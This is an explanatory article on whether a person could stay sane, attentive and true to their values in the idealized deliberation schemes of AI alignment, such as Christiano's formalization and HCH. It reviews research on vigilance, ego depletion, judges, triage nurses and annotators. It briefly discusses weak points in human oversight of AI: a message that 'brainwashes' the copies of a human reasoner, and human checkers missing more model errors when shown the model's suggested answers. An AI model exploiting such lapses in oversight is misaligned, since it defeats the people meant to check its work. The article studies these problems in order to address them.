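# Human psychological stability under very long or endlessly repeated deliberation

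## What is asked of the human in idealized deliberation

Idealized deliberation is an imagined process in which a person thinks under far better conditions, or for far longer, than real life allows, and whose result other people treat as authoritative. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want, took up the idea because it seemed to offer a way to give a very capable machine a goal without writing the goal down first. Some of their proposals imagine one person thinking for centuries, while others imagine the same person starting afresh millions or billions of times, each time to answer one small question. Both kinds depend on the person staying sane, attentive and true to their own values, but nobody has ever observed a human mind in either situation.

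### Why anyone would define good behaviour this way

Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an entry on a website that explained alignment ideas, describes the problem with the seemingly simpler approach of writing the values down directly. Programmers can't tell a machine to compute what is "right", because the machine needs a computable question and "right" is only a word. If they settled instead for some definition of "liberal democratic values", they would probably want to change it after a little more discussion, but by then they may have built something that follows the first draft for a million years.

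Inferring people's values from their behaviour has a different problem. An observer can look at what people choose, what they say they want, or what they regret, but these measures may disagree in unfamiliar conditions. *why we need a theory of human values*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, compares them to weather instruments in a town that has only sunny days and snowstorms. Air pressure, wind, cloud and temperature all change together there, so any one of them is enough to identify the weather. If it rained, they would no longer agree. A powerful AI would, if all went well, create conditions as unfamiliar as a world without absolute poverty, and nobody knows which measure to trust there. The measures can mislead in ordinary life too. In 1919 some of the Chicago White Sox were trying to lose, so an observer who assumed they wanted to win would have been wrong.

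Indirect normativity, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is meant to avoid both difficulties. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* defines it as specifying an AI's values by reference to something else, such as what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions. The designers describe a process for working out what is good, and the AI's goal is whatever that process would arrive at.

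### One person with unlimited time

In April 2012, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave the idea an exact definition in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. It was the first precisely stated goal he knew of that would not obviously end terribly if a machine pursued it without restriction, though he did not think it was an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

In *formalizing value extrapolation*, the LessWrong post announcing the essay, Christiano proposed taking an emulation of a human (a working simulation of their brain), putting it in a hypothetical environment with powerful resources, and adopting whatever values it eventually decides on. His reason was that, with catastrophe threatening, people would do well to spend their effort on staying alive and leave what philosophy they could to "someone on a more relaxed schedule".

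In this construction, H is a mathematical description of one particular person's brain, which a search would reconstruct from brain scans, and T is an idealized computer with unlimited speed and memory. The person can run anything on T, including simulations of other minds or of the AI itself, and eventually outputs a number, U. The AI tries to make U as large as possible, and the person can make U depend on how the AI behaves.

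Nobody needs to run the deliberation, because the AI only has to reason about what the person would conclude. Christiano thought it could often do this without the details. For example, a machine that can't calculate U could still infer that torturing people would score badly under U, since people can already infer that themselves.

The outcome depends on the imaginary person's sanity, because the AI pursues whatever it predicts that person would conclude. If the person would go mad in the fortieth year and type nonsense, a competent AI will predict the nonsense and pursue it. Under the definition, nobody outside the process is responsible for rejecting a bad result.

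### One person, copied many times

Four years later, Christiano described a different idealization in *Humans Consulting HCH*, posted in January 2016 and reposted in 2018. A man named Hugh has a machine that answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. So Hugh consults a copy of Hugh, who consults another copy, and so on. HCH is a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". Christiano called it the best way he then had to specify "a human's enlightened judgment", but said it had plenty of problems.

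Readers wondered how this process could ever finish. It can't if Hugh merely passes each question on, because the passing never ends and no one does any work. A commenter, Vaniver, described a strategy that does finish. Hugh answers a question when he can and otherwise splits it into smaller ones. Given a mathematical conjecture, he might see that he could prove it from lemmas A, B and C, and send each lemma to a separate copy of himself. The copy working on A may split it into three smaller lemmas. Eventually some copy gets a question easy enough to answer alone, and the answers travel back up. The whole branching structure is the tree, and each copy working on one question is a node. Messages mostly go up and down the tree rather than between branches, so different branches might prove the same lemma thousands of times.

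Rafael Harth, in another comment under Christiano's post, pointed out that HCH is a family of schemes with two parameters, the person *h* and the time *t* that each copy has to think. *t* is the node time limit, measured in time as the copy experiences it. Time stops for a copy while it waits for an answer from the copies below, so waiting doesn't count toward the limit. By choosing *h* and *t*, a designer chooses whose weaknesses every copy will have and how long those weaknesses have to appear in each one.

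No one could build this tree out of people, but iterated amplification is a training scheme that approximates it with a model. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) starts from a human expert who answers questions with the help of several copies of a model, X. The expert breaks a question into subquestions, X answers those, and the expert combines the results. X then trains on the whole team's answers. At the beginning X answers at random, so the expert gets no useful help and X learns only what the expert can answer alone. Once X can handle those questions, the expert can use its help to answer slightly harder ones, X learns from the better answers, and the process repeats. To save the expert's time, a second model learns to imitate the expert's own moves (which subquestion to ask, what to conclude) and generates X's training data.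 If all goes well, the finished model approximates an exponentially large team of copies of the expert.

The 2018 experiments involved no human deliberation. Christiano and colleagues replaced the expert with a hand-written algorithm on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, and wrote that the results gave no evidence about whether people can break up interesting real tasks. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, described HCH as the limit that a purely imitative version of the scheme would approach given infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time. Hubinger wrote that the safety of this limit is likely to depend heavily on the specific humans in the tree and the policy they follow. Current systems that divide a question among many workers use models rather than people as the nodes.

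### What the person remembers, and when they stop

The two idealizations put the person in very different situations.

In **one long run**, as in the 2012 proposal, a single continuous mind deliberates for years, centuries or more and keeps all its memories, including those of its mistakes and grievances. The person can't talk to anyone from the real world, though they can fill the simulation with copies of themselves or emulations of others. The run has no time limit and ends when the person decides that they have an answer. Christiano wanted them to be free to start computations of any length during the run.

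In **many short runs**, as in HCH, the same starting mind runs repeatedly, for a short time each run. The person remembers their own life up to the moment of the saved state, but nothing from the other runs. They receive a question from the copy above and answers from the copies below. They stop when they answer or when the node time limit expires, and the next run begins from the original saved state (a reset).

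A reset doesn't erase everything, because copies still pass questions, answers and notes to one another. The tree needs these messages to work, but they could also spread one copy's bad idea to another. The commenter cousin_it imagined an extreme case, a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. Christiano conceded that when the chain of questions never ends, the definition of HCH allows more than one solution, and that someone would have to rule out the bad ones.

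An example gives the scale. Take a tree of ten levels in which every node above the bottom level asks ten questions. The number of nodes is

1 + 10 + 10² + … + 10⁹ = (10¹⁰ − 1) / 9 = 1,111,111,111.

If each node gets two hours, the tree contains 2,222,222,222 hours of thinking. That would take one person about 253,500 years in a continuous run, though no copy in the tree exists for longer than two hours. A billion of the nodes, or nine in ten, are on the bottom level, where the person must answer without consulting anyone. The definition of HCH doesn't set the limit at two hours. Harth's illustration used one hour, and cousin_it asked about a ten-level tree with a day per node, which Christiano guessed might get from no calculus to general relativity.

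### What the critics fear

The first objections to the psychology appeared in comments on the 2012 announcement. One commenter described the scenario to Christiano as a kidnapping in which the victim is put in a box and must spend the rest of their life on an obvious moral question, such as whether to cure Brad of cancer. The victim might grow resentful, become mentally ill after the first ten years, and give the wrong answer out of spite. The commenter saw no easy fix, because nobody can simply remove boredom or resentment from a brain, and entertainment might distract the person or change their values. And if the simulation ends as soon as they answer, they may think about little except their own death.

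Christiano replied that the box was not quite the right picture, because a person with unlimited computing power would, among the first things they did, make themselves an extremely pleasant place to work and create a community to work alongside them. He granted that their values might shift in other ways. For example, anyone next to an apparently infinite computer would realise that they were in a hypothetical situation, and might change their mind about how much people in hypothetical situations matter.

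Letting the person build a world and a society of emulated people addresses loneliness better than it addresses other problems, because it gives the person more work and more chances to go wrong. Commenters pointed out that someone designing their own world would make early choices that shape all the later ones, and would be strongly tempted to enjoy the world and put off the problem forever. The first person would also have to organise the society and keep it productive while preventing value drift, a change in values that people would not endorse if they understood how it came about, both in the society and in themselves. One commenter judged this "far too hard for one person".

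A later exchange in the comments under *why we need a theory of human values* was about who could catch such failures. A defender of the 2012 proposal asked why virtual humans in an ideal environment would not at least come close to the truth about human values, and how anyone could expect to do better. The sceptic answered that these humans might end up "getting very twisted in that ideal environment" in unforeseen ways, and that a procedure with known ways of failing can't serve as the definition of what people value. The defender replied that the people inside can foresee failures too, and could quarantine part of the process and study it from outside. The sceptic said they might see the problem only after they had altered themselves, and that adding many different people to catch each other's blind spots would introduce its own social pressures.

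Quarantine is effective against errors that leave a person's judgment intact, but much less effective if their judgment breaks down, because they would be using that impaired judgment to look for the problem.

Wei Dai, a long-standing writer on alignment, named the general worry "human safety problems". *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* begins with two known faults of machine-learning systems, which go wrong on inputs built to fool them and on inputs unlike those they trained on. Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be free of similar faults. A wiki page, *Human safety problem*, quotes a blunter version, in which the human is "a really badly designed AI" that has passed certain tests on a very narrow range of inputs. The analogy may be too harsh, because people can reason explicitly and sometimes notice when their intuitions don't fit a situation. How far that protects them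 is an empirical question. Neither side in these exchanges had data, and Dai has asked for empirical evidence of how much of a problem human unsafety really is.

Such evidence has to come in pieces, because the person could fail in several separate ways, and a cure for one may do nothing for another:

- They tire within a single sitting, and their attention slips or they begin to cut corners.
- Their standards slide over thousands of similar decisions.
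- Isolation or boredom makes them ill, or a mental life of centuries proves more than one mind can hold together.
- Their opinions harden or grow more extreme through thinking alone, without any new information.
- Their values change over the years in ways they would once have rejected.
- Existential and philosophical questions distress them so much that they can't work on them well.
- Long, intensive attention to their own mind does them psychological harm.
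- They realise that they are a short-lived copy, and the knowledge frightens them or changes what they are willing to do.
- A breakdown too rare to notice in one lifetime turns up somewhere among a billion runs, or strikes many copies together because they share the same mind and the same input, which is a correlated failure.

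## Mental fatigue within one sitting

Mental fatigue within one sitting is the easiest of these failures to study, because an experimenter can cause it in half an hour. Psychologists have done this since the 1940s, mostly with tasks more monotonous than moral philosophy, and performance usually falls. They still disagree about why, particularly about whether people become less able to do the task or just stop trying as hard. This matters for a tree of copies because a copy that has stopped trying can still write a fluent answer, and the copy above it sees only the answer.

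### The clock test

During the Second World War, British radar operators flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching a screen for blips from German submarines. The chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection* recounts that these operators had trained extensively and had obvious reasons to do well, but missed more and more blips as a watch went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

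Mackworth's experiment, published in 1948, used a fake clock. Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, describes a six-inch pointer that moved the same distance around a plain white surface every second. It skipped a step twelve times in 20 minutes, or about once in every hundred moves, and the participant had to report each skip. Some people watched for an hour, some for two hours, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break.

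Accuracy fell by about 10 percent after the first half-hour, then more slowly for the rest of the two hours. The people who took the break recovered completely. In another version, participants watched the clock for two hours while also waiting for a telephone call. Waiting made their performance worse overall, but it rose sharply when the call came after an hour with a message encouraging them to try harder. In *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of this research, Klein and Feltmate (2025) report instead that the interruption helped and that urging people to be especially attentive did nothing. Performance recovered after the call in both accounts, and it is hard to see how a call could have replenished anything that an hour of watching had used up.

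### Less able, or less willing?

Psychologists call this fall in the detection of rare signals the vigilance decrement. A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues, which Klein and Feltmate summarise, estimated its size from 138 experimental conditions in 42 studies. It compared how well people could tell targets from other items at the beginning and end of a session. On average, this ability fell by 0.71, or about seven-tenths, of a measure of the ordinary variation in the experiment.

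Only about 40 of the conditions used letters, digits or other symbols, and even those were very different from reasoning. In one, people looked for a zero among blurry digits.

See and colleagues measured sensitivity, but people can also report fewer targets because they have become more reluctant to say they saw one. Signal detection theory, a method for analysing decisions under uncertainty, separates the two. If H is the proportion of targets a person reports and F is the proportion of other items they report by mistake, then

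d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, measured in standard deviations. A higher d′ means that the person can tell targets and non-targets apart more easily. A higher c means that they need more convincing before they respond.

Separating sensitivity from caution works badly when people make almost no false reports, as they usually do in these experiments. Suppose someone catches 90 percent of the targets and wrongly reports 1 percent of the other items, so that d′ is 1.28 + 2.33 = 3.61. If they then become half a unit more cautious without losing sensitivity, their hits fall to 78 percent and their false reports to about 0.2 percent. But in a block with only 75 non-targets, the observed rate of false reports will normally be zero, and z(0) has no finite value, so the researchers have to substitute some small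 number. If they use 1 percent, they get a d′ of 0.78 + 2.33 = 3.11, and a change in caution alone looks like a loss of half a unit of sensitivity.

Thomson and colleagues argued that this had happened in many modern experiments. They tested the idea by asking people to pick out words for four-legged creatures. For one group, they added some words for creatures without four legs, which led to more mistakes. When they compared only the targets with the added words, people still grew more cautious over time, but their sensitivity did not fall. Other researchers objected to both the theory and the method. Klein and Feltmate agree that Thomson and colleagues ignored large parts of the literature, and think that rejecting sensitivity losses altogether is unwarranted.

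People may also stop looking for a while. Someone who is daydreaming or half asleep reports nothing, right or wrong, and in the statistics this can look like a mixture of caution and poorer sensitivity. When researchers reanalysed a large dataset with a method that allows for such lapses, they found evidence of lapses in place of the apparent loss of sensitivity. A 2026 paper by McCarley and colleagues, cited in the editorial *Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026), similarly found that caution, lapses and guessing changed over time but sensitivity did not.

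So the newer evidence leans towards the view that people could still do the task but respond less readily or let their attention drift. This is still a problem for HCH. A copy might have to find the one bad step in a long argument, or the one manipulative message among many ordinary ones. If it has grown cautious about reporting problems, it lets doubtful cases pass, and if its attention has drifted, it lets everything pass. Either way it answers "no problem found", which is the same answer an attentive copy would give after checking a sound argument.

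### The dispute over ego depletion

Roy Baumeister and colleagues introduced the term ego depletion in 1998 for the idea that self-control draws on a limited resource, so using it on one task leaves less for the next. If they were right, a person who spent the first hour resisting distraction would find it harder in the second hour to refuse a convenient conclusion, for example.

The usual experiment has two parts, as Englert and Bertrams (2021) explain in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*. One group starts with a task that takes self-control, and another starts with a similar task that doesn't. Both groups then do a second task that takes self-control, and the experimenters compare how well they do on it. In one of Baumeister's versions, people crossed out every letter *e* in a text until it became a habit, then had to follow complicated rules for which ones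 to skip. The comparison group kept crossing out every *e*.

In 2010 Hagger and colleagues pooled 198 such tests from 83 studies and found an average effect of d = 0.62 (confidence interval 0.57 to 0.67), according to *Ego Depletion in Real-Time*. If scores follow a normal curve, the average depleted person would do worse than about 73 percent of the comparison group, which would be a serious handicap in deliberation.

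Journals prefer positive results, and a small experiment is likely to get one only if it happens to find a large effect. Carter and McCullough looked for this pattern in the same data. One way to correct for it is to plot each study's effect against its standard error and estimate the effect at a standard error of zero. *Cognitive Reserve?*, a review that covers the dispute, reports that this correction eliminated the effect and even slightly reversed its direction. In *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications, and Sifting Signal from Noise*, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016) themselves acknowledged that the corrected effect was close to zero.

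A later meta-analysis by Carter and colleagues included unpublished studies and used stricter rules. *Understanding Performance Decrements in a Letter-Canceling Task* reports that the meta-analysis found a reliable effect on only one kind of second task, standardized tests. This exception matters here because standardized tests are closer to hard thinking than most of the other tasks. But after correcting for publication bias, Carter and colleagues could not distinguish the effects from zero.

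Hagger and Chatzisarantis then organised a much larger test, published in 2016, in which 23 laboratories with 2,141 participants followed a preregistered plan and found no depletion effect. Dang (2016), in a commentary on *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, objected that the laboratories had used a weakened version of the letter-crossing task, which kept the complicated rules but left out the stage in which people form the habit they must later overcome. This is a fair complaint about one task, but it doesn't show that the original estimate was right. Lurquin, Michaelson and colleagues (2016), in *No Evidence of the Ego-Depletion Effect across Task Characteristics and Individual Differences*, also preregistered their plan and found no effect, using a different and popular task in which people must control their attention while watching a video.

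Some psychologists proposed that depletion depends on what people believe about willpower. In 2010 Job, Dweck and Walton reported depletion only among people who thought their willpower was limited. In *Does willpower mindset really moderate the ego-depletion effect?*, Carruth, Ramos and Miyake (2023) considered the statistical evidence shaky, partly because the 2010 study had just 60 participants.

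Vohs and colleagues tried and failed to settle the matter with another preregistered project across many laboratories. Englert and Bertrams replied in 2021 that this project, too, provided no evidence for or against ego depletion. Their objection means that a better-designed task might still show an effect, but after two decades it is not a good reason to expect a large one. By September 2026, Lupiáñez and colleagues were describing much the same disagreement in vigilance research, where several newer theories reject the idea that attention simply runs out.

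Ego depletion experiments test whether one task, usually a short one, makes people perform worse on the next. Even conclusive results would provide little evidence about fatigue over a long day, because someone might do well on the second task and still perform very badly after six hours.

### What might be running out

If nothing runs out, people must get worse for some other reason. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) compares the main possible explanations.

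In the resource account, attention takes effort, and effort uses up a limited supply that only rest restores. Kurzban and colleagues proposed the opportunity-cost model, in which the supply stays the same. While people work, they weigh the benefit of continuing against whatever else they could be doing or thinking about, mostly without noticing. As the alternatives seem more attractive, their attention moves away from the task.

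Other researchers ask whether mental effort depletes or harms the brain. One proposal involves glycogen, an energy store in the cells that support neurons. The brain can draw on this store for short bursts of effort when the steady supply of glucose isn't enough, but does so only if the task seems worth it. Another proposal is that intense mental control could damage the brain if it went on too long, and that the feeling of effort helps prevent this by discouraging people from continuing. Hemmerich and colleagues say researchers need more evidence before they can treat glucose and glycogen as a cause of the vigilance decrement.

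These accounts lead to different expectations for someone who cares about the question, finds it interesting and can stop when they like:

| Explanation | Effect of motivation and interest | Effect of being free to pause |
|---|---|---|
| A supply of attention runs down | Better work overall, but just as steep a decline | Recovery depends on real rest |
| Other activities become more attractive | Little decline for as long as the interest lasts | A short change may be enough |
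| Long effort has a physical cost in the brain | The person can push on for a time, then pays for it | Recovery takes as long as the body needs |

Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026) tested the first two in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*. Students watched characters flash on a screen for 40 milliseconds each and pressed a key whenever they saw a zero rather than a D or a backward D. After each block of about a minute and a half, they had a ten-second pause, during which half saw their accuracy score and the others saw only a countdown. The researchers reasoned that a score might make people try harder throughout but couldn't refill an exhausted supply, so a less steep decline among students who saw their scores would count against the supply theory.

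In the first experiment, 595 students worked for nine minutes. Between the first and last blocks, sensitivity fell by 0.60 standard deviations among students who saw no scores. It essentially didn't fall among those who saw their scores, partly because they improved after seeing the first one. From the second block onwards, sensitivity fell by 0.27 with scores and 0.50 without. The second experiment, with 99 students, doubled the time to 18 minutes, and sensitivity fell by 0.40 with scores and 1.09 without.

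In the third experiment, with 281 students at a different university, the scores had no benefit. Performance declined with or without them. These students did better at the task overall, and Robison and colleagues suspected that differences between the samples explained the result.

The first two experiments count against a simple version of the resource account, in which everyone is already using all they have. They count less against a version in which people hold some energy back, as the glycogen proposal allows, because a score might motivate them to use that reserve. Students who rested for ten seconds after every block still got worse. In an older experiment with a clock-like display and a second task, 30-second pauses every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. The tasks were different, so these two results don't establish a rule about the ideal break.

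Other evidence suggests that motivation matters. Lupiáñez and colleagues describe two recent sets of experiments in which greater motivation or interest reduced both the increase in mind wandering over time and the decline in performance. *Mind wandering is associated with worsening attentional vigilance* (2024) also links wandering thoughts to worse performance as a task goes on. Rewards seem less dependable. Hemmerich and colleagues cite work in which rewards helped only briefly, although letting people set their own pace did help.

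Mind wandering may even help deliberation. Lupiáñez and colleagues note that it may help people consolidate memories and think creatively. A participant in the clock test who thinks about something else misses a skip, but doing so might help a person who has been stuck on a moral question for an hour.

### Twenty minutes, two hours, eight hours

At 20 minutes, the evidence is strong for dull monitoring and weak for hard thinking. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, combined the results of 37 studies and found that the performance loss for stationary signals was small, came quickly and was essentially complete by about 35 minutes. Moving signals produced larger losses, which Teichner attributed to tired eyes, so some of the decline in the classic experiments may be unrelated to thinking. Teichner also sharply criticized the studies because almost none reported all the important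 conditions, and many averaged their results over 10 to 30 minutes, which hid the period when performance fell fastest. The nine- and 18-minute experiments by Robison and colleagues fill part of that gap.

How much people have to do also affects how their performance changes over a sitting. *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur* reports that when some participants had 16 targets in each block of just under two minutes, their misses fell from 29 percent to about 17 percent as they went on. When there were only two targets per block, misses rose from 40 percent to as much as 76 percent, though two targets are too few to make any one block's figure precise. More work doesn't always help, however. *Vigilance decrement and mind-wandering in sustained attention tasks* reports that accuracy at holding back a habitual response fell from 59 to 50 percent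 over four blocks of a demanding task, but stayed at about 65 percent in an easier one.

After 20 minutes, a copy proving a lemma may only be starting to work well, while one screening messages for something rare may already be doing worse. These findings are group averages, however, and Hemmerich and colleagues point out that the smooth average curve often fits individuals badly. Because HCH copies one person, its designers would need to know how that person's attention changes over a sitting, which they could learn only by testing the person repeatedly.

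At **two hours**, the evidence is moderate and mixed. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes experiments by Adams and colleagues in which people monitored between six and 36 sources at once for several hours. They missed many signals throughout, but their performance declined little or not at all. Shalev's conclusion from the clock test, that people cannot maintain performance over long periods, is therefore too sweeping.

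Studies of real jobs are no more conclusive. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* counted 608 studies of the vigilance decrement in a medical database, only four of which took place in real working conditions. One found that radar operators' vigilance declined after 30 minutes of searching for submarines and after 45 minutes of searching for aircraft. Another found no decline among 16 radar operators.

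An interested person who can pause can probably manage two hours of hard thinking. A drop in effort is the more likely problem. In the third experiment by Robison and colleagues, students reported clearly less motivation after 18 minutes than at the start, and it fell as much for those who saw their scores as for those who didn't. A copy in HCH has no score to see, so unless the copy above it checks its work in some other way, both may fail to notice that the lower copy has begun to settle for the first plausible answer.

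The evidence on eight-hour sittings is weak. The clock test lasted at most two hours and the long vigils lasted several, so any estimate for a full day is an extrapolation. Hemmerich and colleagues report that attention varies with the time of day and that lack of sleep makes the decline worse, especially in demanding tasks. Someone who thought hard for eight hours without a break would probably finish less sharp than they began. With meals, walks and the freedom to change problems, they might lose much less, but we can't tell how much less from these experiments.

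## Judgment quality over thousands of similar decisions

Laboratory studies of fatigue rarely last longer than a few hours, but judges, triage nurses and annotators make similar decisions all day, sometimes for years. Their work is the closest real-world equivalent to answering subquestions in HCH. The most famous finding, that judges become far harsher the longer they go without a break, looks much weaker after a decade of criticism, and a careful test in healthcare found no such effect. Annotators can stay accurate on simple tasks for months, but their answers may become more generic and agree less with one another's.

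### The parole judges

*Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) covers 1,112 rulings, mostly on parole requests, by eight experienced Israeli judges over 50 days. A judge heard about 23 cases a day, spent about six minutes on each, and took two food breaks, which divided the day into three sessions. The judges granted about 65 percent of requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end. After a break, the rate returned to about 65 percent.

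Danziger and colleagues suggested that repeated decisions had worn the judges down, and that a tired judge takes the easiest course and leaves the prisoner where they are. Refusing was less work. Unfavourable rulings took 5.2 minutes on average and favourable ones 7.4, and the written verdicts averaged 47 and 90 words. The number of cases a judge had already heard predicted refusals better than the number of minutes elapsed did. This would suggest that deciding itself tired the judges, but the two numbers rose together, so the comparison is weak.

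This explanation assumes that cases came up in an arbitrary order. Danziger and colleagues thought the order was arbitrary because it depended mostly on when each prisoner's lawyer arrived, and judges didn't see the details of a case in advance. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard disagreed later that year, after interviewing people involved in the hearings, including a judge. They reported that prisoners without a lawyer usually went last in a session, and these prisoners are less likely to get parole anyway. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained when they controlled for lawyers. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, noted that Danziger and colleagues hadn't said whether the decline was still as steep.

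Glöckner also showed by simulation that a judge who never gets tired could produce much the same graph. The simulated judge hears cases in random order and has a rough time limit for each session. If the next case looks too long to finish in time, the judge takes the break first. Favourable rulings take longer, so the cases that fit into the last few minutes are mostly ones the judge will refuse. With five minutes left, 12 percent of the favourable cases would still fit, compared with 46 percent of the unfavourable ones. The postponed case comes first after the break, which raises the approval rate there.

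The simulation assumes that the judge has some idea of how long the next case will take, but Danziger and colleagues maintain that the real judges had no such information. When Glöckner removed this assumption, the drop shrank to roughly 15 percent. This smaller drop appeared only when the simulation included a slight correlation between successive rulings and, like the original analysis, left out the last 5 percent of cases in each session. Glöckner also doubted the effect because it was so large. A fall from 65 to 5 percent corresponds to d = 1.96, about three times the uncorrected estimate for ego depletion in the 2010 meta-analysis.

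Newer data from the same parole hearings show a smaller decline. Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025), in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, analysed 804 rulings, including those at the end of each session. Approvals fell from about 60 percent to about 30 percent. They found little sign that judges' time management was the main cause, and the decline didn't depend on whether prisoners had lawyers. Two of the researchers also worked on the 2011 study, so this isn't an independent check. Still, prisoners who appeared later probably fared worse, though by much less than the original graph suggests. Hunger, low mood and fatigue are possible reasons.

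A falling approval rate doesn't show which rulings were wrong, since a judge might be too generous at nine o'clock and about right by noon. Meier and colleagues used the order of cases to estimate the effect of early release, and found that it made prisoners less likely to return to prison. If they are right, many of the late refusals did harm.

### Nurses, doctors and analysts

Researchers have reported similar patterns in other jobs and called them decision fatigue. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* describes earlier findings that doctors prescribed more antibiotics as a shift went on and more opioids for back pain by the end of the day. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* covers 23 articles, including one on 605,835 earnings forecasts. The forecasts were less accurate when analysts issued many in a day.

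But patients who come in at five o'clock may differ from those who come in at nine, and analysts may issue many forecasts on days when forecasting is hard. *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) compares tired and rested people on the same cases. It uses data from a Swedish telephone line where nurses rate how urgently each caller needs to see someone, on a five-point scale. The data covered 231,076 calls and 174 nurses, and the researchers fixed their hypotheses and analysis before they had access to it.

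The morning and afternoon shifts overlapped in the afternoon, when nurses on both shifts answered callers from the same queue. By then, morning-shift nurses had been at work for 6.5 hours on average and had taken about 26 calls, while afternoon-shift nurses had been there for little more than half an hour and had taken about four. If fatigue made nurses fall back on easy answers, the morning-shift nurses should have given higher, safer ratings and been more likely to choose their own usual rating for a given type of complaint.

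Neither predicted effect was large enough to matter. The tired nurses' odds of choosing their usual rating were 1.07 times those of the rested nurses (credible interval 0.94 to 1.20), and their urgency ratings were 0.05 standard deviations higher (−0.002 to 0.10). When the researchers compared calls just before and just after a break, the differences were small and opposite to the prediction. In each of the four tests, the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had the predicted one.

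Nurses gave the highest rating to 14.8 percent of calls at around eight in the morning, 19.3 percent at around six in the evening and 21.1 percent at around midnight. Andersson and colleagues could easily have reported this rise as fatigue, but people who call at midnight may well be sicker, and their local clinic is closed.

The study is weaker than its total number of calls suggests, because the largest of its four tests used only 9,648 of them. That was still enough to detect an effect half the size of the one Persson and colleagues found at an orthopaedic clinic, where the share of patients scheduled for an operation fell from about 40 to 20 percent over half a day. A more serious limitation is that the study measured ratings rather than mistakes. If tired nurses made more errors in both directions, their average rating might not change. The nurses also used decision-support software,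 which may have kept them consistent.

Even so, people can apparently spend a day making skilled, repetitive judgments without shifting towards the safe or habitual answer. This is encouraging for anyone who would have to answer many questions in a row, and it weakens one argument for resetting that person.

### Annotators

Annotators, who label text or images for machine learning, make even shorter and more repetitive decisions. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) followed thousands of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, for up to nine months. Among people who completed at least 100 tasks, average accuracy went from 97.9 to 96.6 percent at describing images, from 88.4 to 87.5 percent at writing questions and answers about them, and from 88.1 to 89.0 percent at checking other people's answers. The time they took to check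 each answer fell from 4.5 seconds to under 3.4.

But their writing became slightly more repetitive. Hata and colleagues found that the share of distinct two-word sequences in consecutive tasks fell from 82.4 to 78.4 percent for descriptions and from 60.7 to 54.0 percent for questions. About 7 percent of the people describing images, and 2 percent of those writing questions, relied on stock sentences that would suit almost any picture. The sentences were true, so a check for accuracy wouldn't catch them. A copy in HCH that answered every moral question with "it depends on the circumstances" might pass a similar check.

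The stable averages may also hide some fatigue. Hata and colleagues tracked each worker from their first task to their last, so the averages might not show a decline if people got worse every evening and recovered overnight. Workers could also stop whenever they liked. In a separate experiment with 1,134 people, some had to score 96 percent on hidden test questions to have their work accepted, while others needed 70 percent. Average accuracy was between 93 and 96 percent in every group, but of the 267 people who faced the strict standard and could see their scores, 200 quit once they fell below it.

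A recent project with only three annotators had a much worse result. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, asked three students to label seven batches of 500 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, by the feeling they expressed. The researchers measured agreement with

κ = (P − 1/5) / (1 − 1/5)

where P is the proportion of pairs of labels that match, and 1/5 is the proportion that would match if people chose among the five labels at random. κ fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last, which means that two students gave a tweet the same label about 94 percent of the time at first and 68 percent at the end. They also began to give the same label several times in a row more often, which may mean that they were paying less attention.

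Haste doesn't seem to explain the decline. The students did speed up, from about 20 seconds per tweet in training to under nine, but mostly early on, while agreement was still high. Agreement depended much more on how close together in time they worked. κ was 0.98 when all three labelled a tweet within a minute of one another and 0.65 when they labelled it more than a day apart. The later batches coincided with tests and deadlines, and the students spread them over weeks. Perhaps each student's standards varied from day to day, or perhaps those who labelled a tweet in the same minute were sitting together and could discuss it, even though the software hid their labels from one another.

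People who judge the work of AI models often answer harder questions. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on tasks such as recognising deception or an unsafe plan. Groups of three people voting without help were right 62.5 percent of the time, compared with 65.3 percent for an AI model. Shi and colleagues did not separately estimate the effect of task order, so their results don't show whether people made more mistakes late in a session.

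They did find that people who saw a model's suggested answers caught fewer of its errors. On questions that the model got wrong, groups of three were right 36.7 percent of the time without suggestions and 20.6 percent with them. However, the researchers couldn't show that they had assigned people to the two conditions at random. The human in iterated amplification also works from a model's answers, and a reset wouldn't make them less inclined to accept a plausible one.

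### What a reset would fix

A reset removes the tiredness caused by earlier questions, because every copy starts as rested as the person was in the saved state. The designers would therefore want to save the person's state after a good night's sleep.

A reset also removes boredom with repetition, because the copy doesn't remember answering the question before. It may still find its one question dull, and unlike workers on Mechanical Turk, it can't leave to look for a better job.

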